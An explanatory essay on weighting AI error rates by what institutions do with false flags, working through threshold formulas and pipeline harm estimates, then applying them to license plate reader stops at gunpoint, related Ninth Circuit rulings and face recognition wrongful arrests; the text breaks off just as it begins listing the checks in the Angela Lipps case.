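# Weighting AI error rates by what institutions do with the errors

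## Error rates, thresholds and the cost of acting on an error

Police forces, courts, schools and benefit offices use AI systems to flag people for attention, and an official or another piece of software then acts on the flag. Some flags are wrong, and the people who build or test such systems usually report how often. The harm also depends on what the institution does next, which may be anything from posting a letter to locking someone up for a month. Weighting error rates by their consequences is an attempt to count both the frequency of errors and the harm they lead to. The method needs only school algebra. It borrows from a theory of decisions that medical researchers worked out in the 1970s, and from safety engineers, who multiply probabilities along a chain of safeguards.

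### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a case that a system flags although the thing it is meant to detect is absent. If the system is meant to detect car thieves, a false positive is an innocent driver it flags, and a false negative is a thief it fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of all innocent drivers that the system flags.

Suppose the system checks 100,000 innocent drivers and 20 thieves. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it wrongly flags 100 innocent drivers, and it catches 18 of the thieves. An officer who receives one of the 118 flags is therefore looking at a thief only about 15% of the time. This share of flags that are correct is the system's precision. If the same traffic included 1,000 thieves and the system still caught 90% of them, it would raise 900 correct flags and the same 100 wrong ones, and its precision would be 90%. The system performs the same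 in both cases, but precision rises because the base rate, meaning how common the thing looked for is among everyone checked, rises from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100.

In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of real cases the system catches and f the false positive rate, then

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

When b is small enough, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, even if f is small. A 0.1% false positive rate means that 0.1% of innocent people are flagged. It is easily misread as meaning that a flagged person is 99.9% likely to be guilty.

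The clearest worked example comes from outside AI, in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests for the US government. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test more accurate than it thought any real polygraph could be. Someone must choose a threshold, the score above which an employee fails. A threshold sensitive enough to catch eight of the ten spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees. A stricter one fails only 39 loyal employees, a false positive rate of about 0.4%, but it passes eight of the spies, so 39 of the 41 people who fail are innocent. The stricter threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but a test that passed everyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

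Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both takes a better test. The National Research Council found that the base rate mattered much more than the threshold or the test's accuracy. It compared the results of one polygraph procedure in two populations. Among criminal suspects, half of them guilty, a person who failed had an 81% chance of being deceptive. Among employees, 1 in 1,000 of whom was deceptive, the chance was 0.4%.

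Low error rates can also come from faulty reasoning. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a system that watches 1,000 attributes of each person, such as places visited and payments made, and flags anyone who matches a suspicious profile on at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching on any one attribute. The chance of matching on 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10^35, which might well reassure a buyer. But the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, and an innocent person matches five by luck on average. The chance of reaching 15 is then 0.0226%, which gives about 226 false flags in a city of a million innocent people. This chance rises steeply with the amount of data the system holds on someone. By the same arithmetic, an innocent person with twice the exposure, who matches ten by luck on average, has roughly an 8%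 chance of being flagged.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, in The Conversation's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, compare the threshold to a control knob that vendors or agencies often set out of public view. Sometimes nobody sets it, and the software's default applies. In scikit-learn, a widely used software library, the default is to flag a case at an estimated probability of 0.5, which the library's own guide, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, calls "most likely not optimal". Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* that 0.5 is a convention. It makes sense when the two errors are equally bad and the model's probabilities are right, and rarely otherwise.

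A better number can be calculated from the costs of the two errors. An officer can stop a driver or let the driver go, and p is the probability that the driver is a thief. C_FP is the cost of stopping an innocent driver, and C_FN is the cost of letting a thief go. Each cost is measured against the correct decision for the same person, so C_FP is how much worse it is to stop an innocent driver than to leave that driver alone. Correct decisions therefore have zero cost.

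If the officer stops the car, the driver is innocent with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the officer lets it go, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Stopping is at least as good when

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), and dividing gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrongful stop is nine times as bad as a missed thief, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and the officer should act only when at least 90% sure. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so the units drop out. Ling and Sheng (2008) give the derivation in this form in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. Dominitz and Manski trace the result to a 1975 medical paper by Pauker and Kassirer, and also find it in a machine learning paper, Elkan's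 *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on whether to offer a donated kidney in the usual order or out of sequence, treats one error as twice as bad as the other and gets a threshold of 2/3.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the cost ratio that a threshold implies. US guidelines recommend some form of preventive treatment for women whose five-year risk of breast cancer is above 0.017. If that number came from the formula, a missed case would be about 58 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Dominitz and Manski looked for the reasoning behind 0.017 in the guidelines' documentation and found none.

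A threshold for acting can be well below one half. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the refusal costs little and the fraud would cost a lot. Elkan also allows costs other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, but all costs must be measured from one fixed baseline. A practice dataset on German loans comes with a cost table in which refusing a good customer costs 1 (the lost profit), lending to a bad one costs 5, and both correct decisions cost 0. Elkan objects that a bank which refuses a loan has the same cash whether the customer was good or bad, so the table mixes a missed gain with a real loss. The table still leads to the right loan decisions because, as Ling and Sheng show, adding a constant to every cost for one type of customer changes no decision. But the mixed baseline can distort totals for different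 sets of customers, which matters when summing harm over a population.

The formula also requires p to be a real probability, and many systems output a score that only looks like one. A score is calibrated if, for example, nine in ten cases scored 0.9 are actual positives. Scores can lose this property when the base rate changes. Suppose a developer trains a system on examples of which half are thieves, and the system gives a driver a score of 0.9 that is calibrated for that mix. If the system is used where 1 driver in 1,000 is a thief, a correction that Elkan proves puts the true probability at about 0.9%, assuming that thieves and innocent drivers each look the same in both places. An officer who compares the raw score with a threshold of 0.9 would still stop that car.

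If the system gives only a yes or no, the best available p for a flagged person is the precision. At the 15% precision in the car example, stopping makes sense only if a missed thief is more than about five and a half times as bad as a wrongful stop.

A single threshold can also work badly when an error hurts some people much more than others. Dominitz and Manski simulated four groups of patients for whom the burden of an unnecessary treatment differed widely, measuring outcomes on a scale where perfect health counts as 1. A planner who knew every group's true probability of illness, but used one badly placed threshold for all four, could lose up to 0.28 compared with the best choice. A cautious planner with no data could do better, holding the worst-case loss to 0.20.

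Most evaluation in machine learning ignores how much harm different errors do. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, was the most common metric at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. Accuracy treats every error as equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, as Flores and colleagues note, that equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. Alternatives include net benefit, a score that subtracts false flags weighted by their harm.

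### From a flag to a harm

All of this takes C_FP as given, but the cost of a false flag depends on the pipeline, the chain of people, rules and systems that acts on a flag from the first alert to the final consequence. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a suspicious spot on a lung. Clinicians order a scan or biopsy before starting chemotherapy, and each step has its own threshold. Courts also use different thresholds at different stages, such as probable cause at one and proof beyond reasonable doubt at another. The National Research Council said that if agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, a failed test should trigger a detailed investigation and never a personnel decision by itself. It also noted that medicine usually has a more accurate follow-up test and the polygraph has none.

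To put a number on a whole pipeline, multiply along it:

harm per innocent person checked = false positive rate × chance the flag is acted on × chance later checks miss the error × severity

The last factor is the cascade severity, the harm a false positive does once every later step has acted on it.

Chemical plant engineers have long used a calculation like this, called layer of protection analysis. Narasimha Himakuntala, writing for the International Society of Automation, describes it as combining the frequency of an initiating event with the failure probabilities of independent protection layers. In teaching slides from Purdue University, the accident happens only if every layer fails, which is why the frequency and probabilities are multiplied. The consultancy Primatech notes that the method gives only order-of-magnitude estimates and that the multiplication is valid only if the events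 are independent.

Reviewers in the same institution may not make independent mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of wrong flags. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 wrong flag in 100 gets past both. If the second reviewer looks at the same blurry photograph and sees the first one's signature under it, the figure could be close to 1 in 10. The formula still holds if each factor is measured on the cases that reached that step, so that the second reviewer's miss rate is the rate among errors the first one let through. An agency has to measure that rate on its own cases because a vendor's brochure can't provide it.

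In an invented example, three institutions use the same system, which has a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each checks 100,000 innocent people and gets 100 false flags. The severity of a false flag's consequences is measured in arbitrary points, and an unnecessary letter scores 1.

- In pipeline A, the institution sends a letter to all 100 people.
- In pipeline B, officers act on 30 of the flags and stop those people at gunpoint. No later check comes before the stop. Each stop has a severity of 200.
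- In pipeline C, the agency acts on 50 of the flags, and later checks catch 45 of the errors. It detains the remaining five people for a month, at a severity of 5,000 each.

| Pipeline | False flags | People harmed | Severity each | Total harm | Harm per innocent person checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: letter | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.001 |
| B: stop at gunpoint | 100 | 30 | 200 | 6,000 | 0.06 |
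| C: month in detention | 100 | 5 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 0.25 |

An evaluation that measured only the false positive rate would score all three pipelines the same. Pipeline C harms the fewest people but does the most harm, 250 times as much as A. To bring C down to A's level by improving the system alone, the developer would need a false positive rate of one in 250,000. Improving the later checks would help sooner. If they caught 49 of the 50 errors, the agency would detain one innocent person, and C's total harm would drop to 5,000, below B's.

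The chain also gives the cost of a false flag, which the threshold formula needs. Dividing each total by 100 flags gives an average of 1 point in A, 60 in B and 250 in C. If the cost of failing to flag a real thief is 20 points in every pipeline (another invented figure), the system should flag someone when the probability that they are a thief reaches about 5% in A (1/21), 75% in B (60/80) and 93% in C (250/270). A vendor that ships the same default threshold to all three will therefore have the wrong threshold for at least two of them.

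### Where the severity numbers come from

The 200 and the 5,000 in the example are made up, and the example doesn't show what they should be. People have tried several ways of finding such numbers. Jacobs and colleagues asked groups of postgraduate students with healthcare experience to list the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly not acting, and then to spread 100 points over the list. The share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly is the threshold. For a decision about drug-resistant tuberculosis, the groups set thresholds near 50%. When students instead judged written patient cases, their decisions implied a threshold of about 36%. For a decision about switching HIV treatment, one group set a threshold of 24% and another 46%. Jacobs and colleagues say that no gold standard exists, and their pilot included health workers but no patients.

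*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical AI systems, weights mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24. Its developers searched for weights that kept the ranking of systems stable. Stability is a sensible property for a benchmark, but it has nothing to do with how much worse a severe harm is for the patient. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* uses a range of cost ratios, fixed in advance, instead of a single one. Raising the ratio from 0.1 to 9 lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.1.

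The National Research Council was more sceptical. It saw no scientific basis for putting some of these costs and benefits on a single numerical scale, and advised against trying to do so for the polygraph. It considered even a narrow category such as "wrongly rejected applicant" too mixed, since turning away a nuclear physicist is a greater loss to both sides than turning away a baggage screener. I think the objection is right about exact figures, but an agency still can't avoid the problem, because any threshold it uses implies a ratio, whether or not anyone writes it down. Often a rough ratio is enough. In the invented example, C is worse than B whenever a month in detention is more than six times as bad as a stop at gunpoint, and people can agree that it is without agreeing on the figure of 5,000.

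The National Research Council thought elected officials or the people they designate should make the tradeoff between false positives and false negatives. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, would have a public process set the acceptable failure rate before testing starts, and forbids leaving it to the developer. Dominitz and Manski show that if a model's probabilities are correct, the forecaster can hand them over and someone else can set the thresholds afterwards without losing anything. If the model is wrong in unknown ways, a threshold that would suit a correct model may be a poor choice, and whoever sets it needs to know how the model fails.

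## License plate readers and armed traffic stops

American police use real systems like the invented pipeline in which a false flag ends in a stop at gunpoint. Automated license plate readers photograph passing cars, convert each plate to text and compare it with a hot list of plates police are looking for. If the software misreads one character or nobody has deleted an old record, a match can send several armed officers after a driver who has done nothing wrong.

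### From a read to a stop

According to the *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, about 1,500 of the city's patrol cars have an Axon license plate reader in their video system, and some 140 of those have a second reader on the roof. Another 298 cameras are on poles and seven are on trailers. The patrol car readers scan whenever the engine is running.

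Software checks each plate against three lists, one each from the state justice department, the city police and the county sheriff. A plate stays on the state list until the agency that entered it removes it. The sheriff's entries also have no expiry date, while those that city officers type in by hand lapse after three days. If police in another town recover a stolen car and forget to update the state list, Los Angeles officers will keep getting alerts for it.

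When a plate matches, an alert appears on the patrol car's computer, but it doesn't immediately show why the plate is on the list. The driver could be a car thief or a missing person, and the officer has to look it up. Department policy requires officers to try to verify the record before stopping anyone. They may ignore the alert, and usually do. Those who act on it often make a high-risk stop, in which they call for backup and a helicopter, draw their weapons, take cover behind their own car and order the occupants out.

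A false alert can occur because the camera mistakes a 0 for an O, or because a person types the wrong plate into the list, leaves an old one on it or misunderstands the alert. The accuracy figures that vendors advertise cover only the camera. *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (Institute for Justice, 2026) reports that Flock Safety, the leading vendor, claims to capture 93% of plates correctly. *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras* (Hughes, 2026) gives the company's claim as 99%. Flock's cameras make about 20 billion reads a month, so the two figures imply about 1.4 billion and 200 million misreads a month, respectively.

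Almost none of those misreads affects anyone, because a misread causes a false alert only if the wrong string happens to be on a hot list. But so few scanned cars are actually on a hot list that a small number of false alerts can still outnumber the correct ones. The Institute for Justice reports that police in Roseville, California, received 1,427 Flock alerts over two years for cars supposedly stolen or used in a felony, and that the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of them.

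### Two months in Los Angeles

The Office of the Inspector General examined alerts from August and September 2025. The department's cameras made 210,568,103 reads in those two months, and the in-car readers sent officers 50,183 alerts. Many were repeats, as when several patrol cars at the same scene each scanned the same plate. The alerts concerned 5,911 different plates.

Officers recovered 337 stolen cars as a result. They also confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches but found, on investigation, that the cars were not stolen. A test of reading accuracy would count all 161 as successes because the cameras had read the plates correctly. The office attributed these alerts to out-of-date records, such as a plate that stays on a list after the owner has the car back. In its reply, the department blamed delays by other jurisdictions and by vehicle owners, according to 404 Media's *LAPD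 Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*.

How bad an error rate this is depends on what the 161 are divided by.

| Compared with | Number | The 161 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All plate reads | 210,568,103 | 0.00008%, or 1 in 1.3 million |
| Plates that set off an in-car alert | 5,911 | 2.7% |
| Alerts resolved as "stolen" or "not stolen" | 498 | 32% |

The first share, which a vendor would prefer to publish, is too low. It counts reads from every camera in the city but alerts only from the in-car readers, because the roof-mounted system keeps no record of what officers did. The same car also passes many cameras in two months, so the rate per driver is higher than the rate per read. The last share is more useful to an officer deciding how to approach a car. About one in three of the alerts that officers followed to a conclusion pointed to a car that had not been stolen. This figure is also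 rough, because officers did not follow up a random sample of alerts.

The data have other problems. Officers record what they did by choosing one option from a menu, and if they choose nothing, the software enters "no action taken". That label covers 4,575 of the alerts. The office also found 1,182 alerts in which the recorded action did not match what happened, often because several officers had logged the same incident. If these groups were separate, only 154 of the 5,911 alerts would remain for every other outcome, which is fewer than the 161 alone, so the categories must overlap. The office warned that the data could not give a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

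Two news reports drew conclusions that the figures don't support. Straight Arrow, in *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen*, reported a 32.3% error rate for Flock's cameras, but the alerts came from Axon's readers, which had read the plates correctly. 404 Media reported that police had pulled over 161 innocent people, but the Office of the Inspector General wrote only that the cars turned out not to be stolen. Some may have been parked and empty, and officers may have cleared others on the computer without stopping them.

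The office did not report how many of the 161 errors ended with guns pointed at someone, which is the count that matters most for harm. It did review body camera video of the 68 stops that led to arrests, in which 74 people were arrested. Officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of those stops, or about two-thirds. If they had treated the 161 the same way, they would have drawn guns on the occupants of about 109 innocent cars in two months. The true number is probably much lower. Officers recovered 337 cars but made arrests in only 68 stops, which suggests that many of the cars were parked and empty. The number could be ten or eighty, which would mean very different amounts of harm from the same 161 errors.

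The office recommended that the department stop adding cameras until the public has had a chance to comment, and that it use a standard method to record every stop that begins with an alert. The department let its agreement with Flock expire.

### Wrongful stops elsewhere

Nobody keeps a national count of wrongful stops. The Institute for Justice assembled a partial count from press reports and court records and found 27 cases between 2018 and July 2026, most of them since 2023. Officers pointed guns at innocent people in nearly two-thirds of the cases. The camera misread the plate in about a third, and the rest came from human error, such as entering the wrong plate or misinterpreting an alert. The list has since grown to 36 entries, but these proportions describe the original 27.

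The institute is a law firm that is suing San Jose, California, and Norfolk, Virginia, over their plate readers, so it has an interest in the answer. How its cases were selected matters more than its motives, though. A newspaper is much more likely to report a family held at gunpoint than a driver who got an apology and drove on, so two-thirds is probably too high for wrongful stops in general. The total of 27 is surely too low, as the institute says itself. The institute left out readers mounted on vehicles, so none of the Los Angeles alerts would qualify. Its separate, longer list, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), includes officers who used the cameras to stalk former partners, which is deliberate misuse and a different problem from false positives.

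Oak Park, Illinois, publishes regular figures. Typically, a third or more of the stops that followed a Flock alert there ended with officers releasing the driver because of a problem with the data. This per-stop rate is a better guide to harm than any figure available for Los Angeles. Oak Park's oversight board also saw no evidence that the cameras had played a meaningful role in any investigation since 2022, and the village ended its contract in August 2025. If the board was right, residents were subjected to these errors for very little benefit, whereas Los Angeles at least recovered 337 cars.

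The harm varied widely between cases. In Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, a Flock camera misread one digit on an SUV's plate. Officers ordered a couple out at gunpoint and handcuffed them while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back. The officers discovered the mistake several minutes later, and one said the cameras were not "completely perfect". In Toledo, Ohio, a camera misread a 7 as a 2, and officers set a dog on the driver and jailed him for several hours.

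The longest detentions on the institute's list came from searches, not live alerts. San Diego police looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking in 2025 had no plate number, so they searched Flock's records by make, model and colour. The search returned a different red Alfa Romeo that had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail. Drivers in Atlanta and two Florida counties spent 30, 13 and 12 days in jail after similar mistakes. Officers usually discover a misread plate when they look at the car at the roadside, but a car matched by its appearance still looks like the right one after the arrest.

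Police can also have the correct information and go ahead anyway, as in a stop in Gunnison, Colorado, shortly after midnight on 27 September 2026. *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026), from the small local news site The Denver Focal, recounts the events based on the officer's report and body camera video. The television station 9NEWS obtained both, according to *Police Pull over Mom and 2 Teens at Gunpoint After Flock Alert* (lamplighter, 2026), a forum post that links to the station's story.

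1. A Flock camera sent a stolen-vehicle alert to the officer's phone. The plate in the alert differed by one character from the plate of Kimberly Yadon, who was driving her daughter and the daughter's friend, both 15, home from a bonfire.
2. The photograph was dark and blurry. One character looked like a K to the officer, and he concluded that this was the car.
3. He asked dispatch to run the plate. Dispatch found no record of a stolen car.
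4. He asked again, with the letter O in place of a zero. Dispatch again found nothing.
5. He kept following the car with two sheriff's deputies behind him, then stopped it, drew his handgun and ordered the passengers out one at a time.
6. He recognized the daughter from his work at her school, lowered the gun and told the deputies it was probably the wrong vehicle. He still patted down the friend, a Black boy, though not the mother or daughter.

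After the family had left, dispatch told the officer that the stolen plate belonged to a trailer. The family asked whether race had played a part in the stop, and the department apologized and stopped responding to Flock alerts. The camera got one character wrong, as in Sherwood. Here, though, two checks had caught the error before the officer drew his gun, and he trusted the alert more than either check.

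Outdated records cause similar harm. On 6 August 2026, officers in Brookfield, Wisconsin, pointed guns at Amber Newell on an interstate highway after a Flock alert tied her car to a homicide in Milwaukee. According to a Fox 6 Milwaukee story, reposted by DFG (2026) in *Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person*, the officers called the Milwaukee police, who told them they no longer needed the car or anyone in it. Milwaukee's staff had failed to remove the alert. Newell lost two jobs because of the stop, according to FOX 13 in *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026). Calling the Milwaukee police before the stop would have revealed the error.

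How a department responds to an alert can matter more than the alert itself. *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops* (Hoggard, 2026) describes how police in Plymouth, Minnesota, detained Joel Feder, an editor of the car journalism website The Drive, and his wife in the summer of 2026 over a Range Rover he was reviewing. The Institute for Justice calls the alert a misread, while 404 Media says that police in California had entered the plate as stolen. *A Flock Camera Error Ended With An Auto Journalist Detained By Police* (Kalmowitz, 2026) reports that the Plymouth officers told the couple that police in neighbouring Minneapolis would definitely have come with guns drawn. If they were right, the danger from the false alert depended on which city the car was in.

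### What courts require before officers draw guns

American constitutional law already separates the decision to stop a car from the decision about how much force to use. An officer can stop a person briefly on reasonable suspicion, meaning specific grounds to think the person may be involved in a crime. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard. Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, apply these rules to stops of cars that police wrongly believed were stolen.

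In the Ninth Circuit case *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a license plate reader on a police car misread Denise Green's plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750 late one night in 2009. San Francisco trained its officers to check the plate by eye and confirm that the number was on the wanted list before acting on an alert. The officers with the reader had a suspect in custody and their photograph of the plate was blurry, so they skipped the visual check and radioed dispatch for the other. Dispatch confirmed that 5SOW750 was wanted and added that it belonged to a gray GMC truck.

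Sergeant Kim, who was nearby and had heard all this, saw Green's burgundy Lexus go past. He matched the first three characters of her plate and called for backup. While waiting behind her at a red light, he had a clear view of the plate but did not read the rest. Then at least four officers pointed guns at her, including a shotgun. Kim had her kneel and handcuffed her. She was 47, had no criminal record and did everything they told her to do. Kim ran her actual plate only after searching her and the car. By her account, the stop lasted up to 20 minutes.

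A lower court had ruled for the city without a trial. The Ninth Circuit reversed and left a jury to decide whether the stop was lawful, whether it amounted to an arrest and whether the force was excessive. The city did not dispute that an unconfirmed alert is not enough to justify a stop. EFF, a digital rights group, interpreted the case as notice to police that a person must verify an alert before they stop a car.

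The other half of the ruling bears more directly on severity. The court reasoned that good grounds for stopping Green would not by themselves justify guns and handcuffs. The stop involved none of the special circumstances in which its earlier cases had allowed such tactics, such as when a suspect resists or seems likely to flee, when police have information that the suspect is armed, or when a violent crime has just happened or is about to.

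The Ninth Circuit's *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024) arose from a 2019 stop that involved no plate reader. Hasmik Chinaryan was driving a black Suburban limousine home from a Father's Day gathering, two days after someone had stolen a similar one. The state motor vehicle department had mailed her family the wrong plates, so when a sergeant checked the number, records matched it to a Dodge Ram. About a dozen officers and a helicopter crew took part in the stop. Officers made Chinaryan lie face down in the road and pointed a rifle and a shotgun towards her two passengers, her teenage daughter and a friend. The daughter wet herself from fear. Officers kept all three in handcuffs for about nine minutes after the mistake had become apparent.

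In deciding whether the case should go to trial, the court ruled that reasonable suspicion of car theft does not justify such tactics without some need specific to the case. It refused to ban high-risk stops of suspected stolen cars outright, since a jury might find them reasonable in another case. The appeals court revived the claims against individual officers but let stand an earlier jury verdict for the city and its police department.

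The officers argued that they were surer of their suspects than the San Francisco officers had been of Green. The court replied that greater certainty about the theft had no bearing on whether the occupants were armed or dangerous. The threshold for stopping the car therefore applies to the chance that it is stolen, while the threshold for pointing guns at the people inside applies to the chance that they are dangerous. A better plate reader improves only the first estimate.

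Police could answer that the second probability needn't be high. Officers testified that stolen cars often involve armed people, and the threshold formula allows action on a small chance of danger when missing a danger would be far worse than a false alarm. If one in 20 occupants of stolen cars were dangerous, drawing guns would make sense whenever failing to draw on a dangerous person was at least 19 times as bad as drawing on a harmless one. An officer worried about being shot might well accept that ratio.

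This answer has two weaknesses. First, plate reader alerts are often wrong, so the chance of danger is lower after an alert than in a car that really is stolen. In Los Angeles, where about a third of resolved alerts were wrong, the 1 in 20 chance would fall to about 1 in 30, and the required ratio would rise to about 29. Second, there is little evidence to settle the starting figure of 1 in 20. Of the 68 arrests that the Office of the Inspector General studied, three led to a charge of possessing a firearm as a felon, but that charge doesn't cover everyone who carried a weapon, and others faced charges such as robbery or assault.

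Stopping a car without drawing guns is also less dangerous than the argument assumes. In *Chinaryan*, the court described an intermediate kind of stop that Los Angeles officers are trained to make. They keep their guns holstered, take cover behind their car doors, order the occupants out and have them lift their clothing to show that no weapon is in the waistband. Drawing guns improves safety less compared with this kind of stop than compared with walking up to the driver's window. It also creates a risk that an officer will fire when someone moves suddenly.

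### Would checking the plate be enough?

Many people conclude from these cases, with good evidence, that officers only need to read the plate before they act, and that nobody needs to weight the reader's errors by their consequences. Sergeant Kim admitted that if he had read Green's full plate, he would have had no grounds to stop her. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, made four Black children aged 6 to 17 lie on their stomachs. The police chief later told 9NEWS that plate readers recognize numbers and not states, and that her officers' first mistake was failing to confirm that the car was stolen. Officers can also make the error without a camera. In Frisco, Texas, in 2023, officers aimed guns at a 13-year-old boy who had his hands up after one of them got a plate wrong, the AP reported in *Family mistakenly held at gunpoint by Texas police*.

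Checking plates is clearly worth doing and would have prevented some of the worst cases here, but it can't prevent those that begin with a bad record. Los Angeles officers had correctly confirmed all 161 plates. Checking the same outdated list again doesn't help. The call that cleared Amber Newell worked because the Brookfield officers reached the agency that had requested the alert, which had information missing from the list.

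Having a rule doesn't mean that officers follow it. San Francisco trained its officers to make both checks in 2009, and Los Angeles policy requires an attempt at verification. In Gunnison the officer made the checks, received the right answer twice and still stopped the car. A department can't assume that required checks will catch every wrong alert. Plate readers also create more chances for error. A patrol officer who types in plates by hand might check a few dozen in a shift, whereas the Los Angeles readers put about 97 new plates a day in front of officers, in addition to repeats.

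Weighting is a way of choosing between better procedures, and the objection's more serious mistake is to treat it as an alternative to them. Suppose a department acts on 90 wrong alerts a year, 30 caused by cameras misreading plates and 60 by bad records. Officers draw guns in 60 of the 90 stops. These numbers are invented, but the proportions follow the Institute for Justice's list.

Suppose the department can train its officers thoroughly in only one new rule. If the rule is to always read the plate, and this catches every misread, wrongful stops fall from 90 to 60 and those at gunpoint from 60 to 40. If the rule is to draw guns only for a specific reason, as the court's rulings suggest, and officers find such a reason in a tenth of the wrongful stops, the department still makes 90 wrongful stops, but only nine at gunpoint.

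| | Wrongful stops | At gunpoint | Guns holstered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Always read the plate | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Specific reason for guns | 90 | 9 | 81 |

The plate check is better by error count alone, since it removes a third of the errors and the rule on guns removes none. But suppose a wrongful stop does 1 unit of harm with guns holstered and G units at gunpoint. Total harm is then 40G + 20 with the plate check and 9G + 81 with the rule on guns. The rule on guns does better when 31G is greater than 61, or when a gunpoint stop is more than about twice as bad as an ordinary mistaken one. Few people who have watched the video from Aurora would put G lower than that. The family in that case said the issue was how officers handled the plate mix-up, not the mix-up itself.

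The calculation leaves out any extra danger to officers from keeping their guns holstered. A department would have to estimate that danger and add it to the second rule's total. The department could use its own records for this if they showed, for each alert, whether officers stopped the car and drew guns, and whether the people inside were armed.

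## Face recognition and wrongful arrests

The San Diego officers who arrested three innocent people in a red Alfa Romeo had searched for cars that looked like the one they wanted. A face search creates the same problem with people. An officer gives the software a picture of an unknown suspect, and it returns the people on file who look most like the suspect. If the suspect isn't on file, the best match is an innocent person with a similar face, and anyone who then compares the two photographs will see the resemblance.

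### How a face search works

British police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an accuracy test. The software scores each photograph on file for its similarity to the submitted picture and gives the officer a ranked list of the highest-scoring candidates. Two settings limit this list, its maximum length and the threshold, which is the minimum score a candidate needs to appear. With no threshold the list is never empty, so a search for someone who isn't on file returns only the wrong people.

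The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results of that test. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, mixed pictures of 401 volunteers into about 180,000 real custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was on file and 3,914 for volunteers whose picture had been left out. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. As the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.90, the share of on-file volunteers that the software found fell from 99.8% to 91.9%, and the share of searches for missing volunteers that returned somebody else fell from 32.6% to zero.

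How much an officer can conclude from a list depends on the base rate, which here is how often suspects are on file. This example uses an invented figure of 100 in every 1,000 searches being for someone on file, but the error rates in the table are the laboratory's.

| Threshold | Lists that include the right person | Lists for someone not on file | Share of lists that include the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
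| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 100 | 293 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 99 | 24 | 80% |
| 0.85 | 97 | 2 | 98% |
| 0.90 | 92 | 0 | 100% |

Real searches probably do worse, because the volunteers' photographs were generally good and stills from a shop camera often aren't.

Cameras that scan passers-by for people on a watchlist have a better record. POST, the British parliament's science research office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct. Officers can also clear up a wrong alert on the spot, although this isn't always quick. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

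### A lead, not an identification

Police forces usually tell officers that a face match is a lead and does not identify anyone. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, calls the results intelligence, not evidence. It requires a trained operator and then an investigating officer to look at each match, and to seek other evidence before they act.

The software can't enforce the rule, because it returns the same list whether the officer then checks an alibi or writes a warrant application. In the formula for harm along a pipeline, the rule affects the chance that someone acts on a flag and the chance that later checks miss the error, but not the false positive rate. Testing the software therefore can't show whether a force follows the rule, and the National Physical Laboratory excluded the officers' review from its evaluation.

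### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank thefts. She had never been to North Dakota, according to the complaint described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). She spent more than five months in jail and lost her home and car. In September 2026 she sued the city and a detective for $10 million.

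Someone could have caught the mistake at each of these points:

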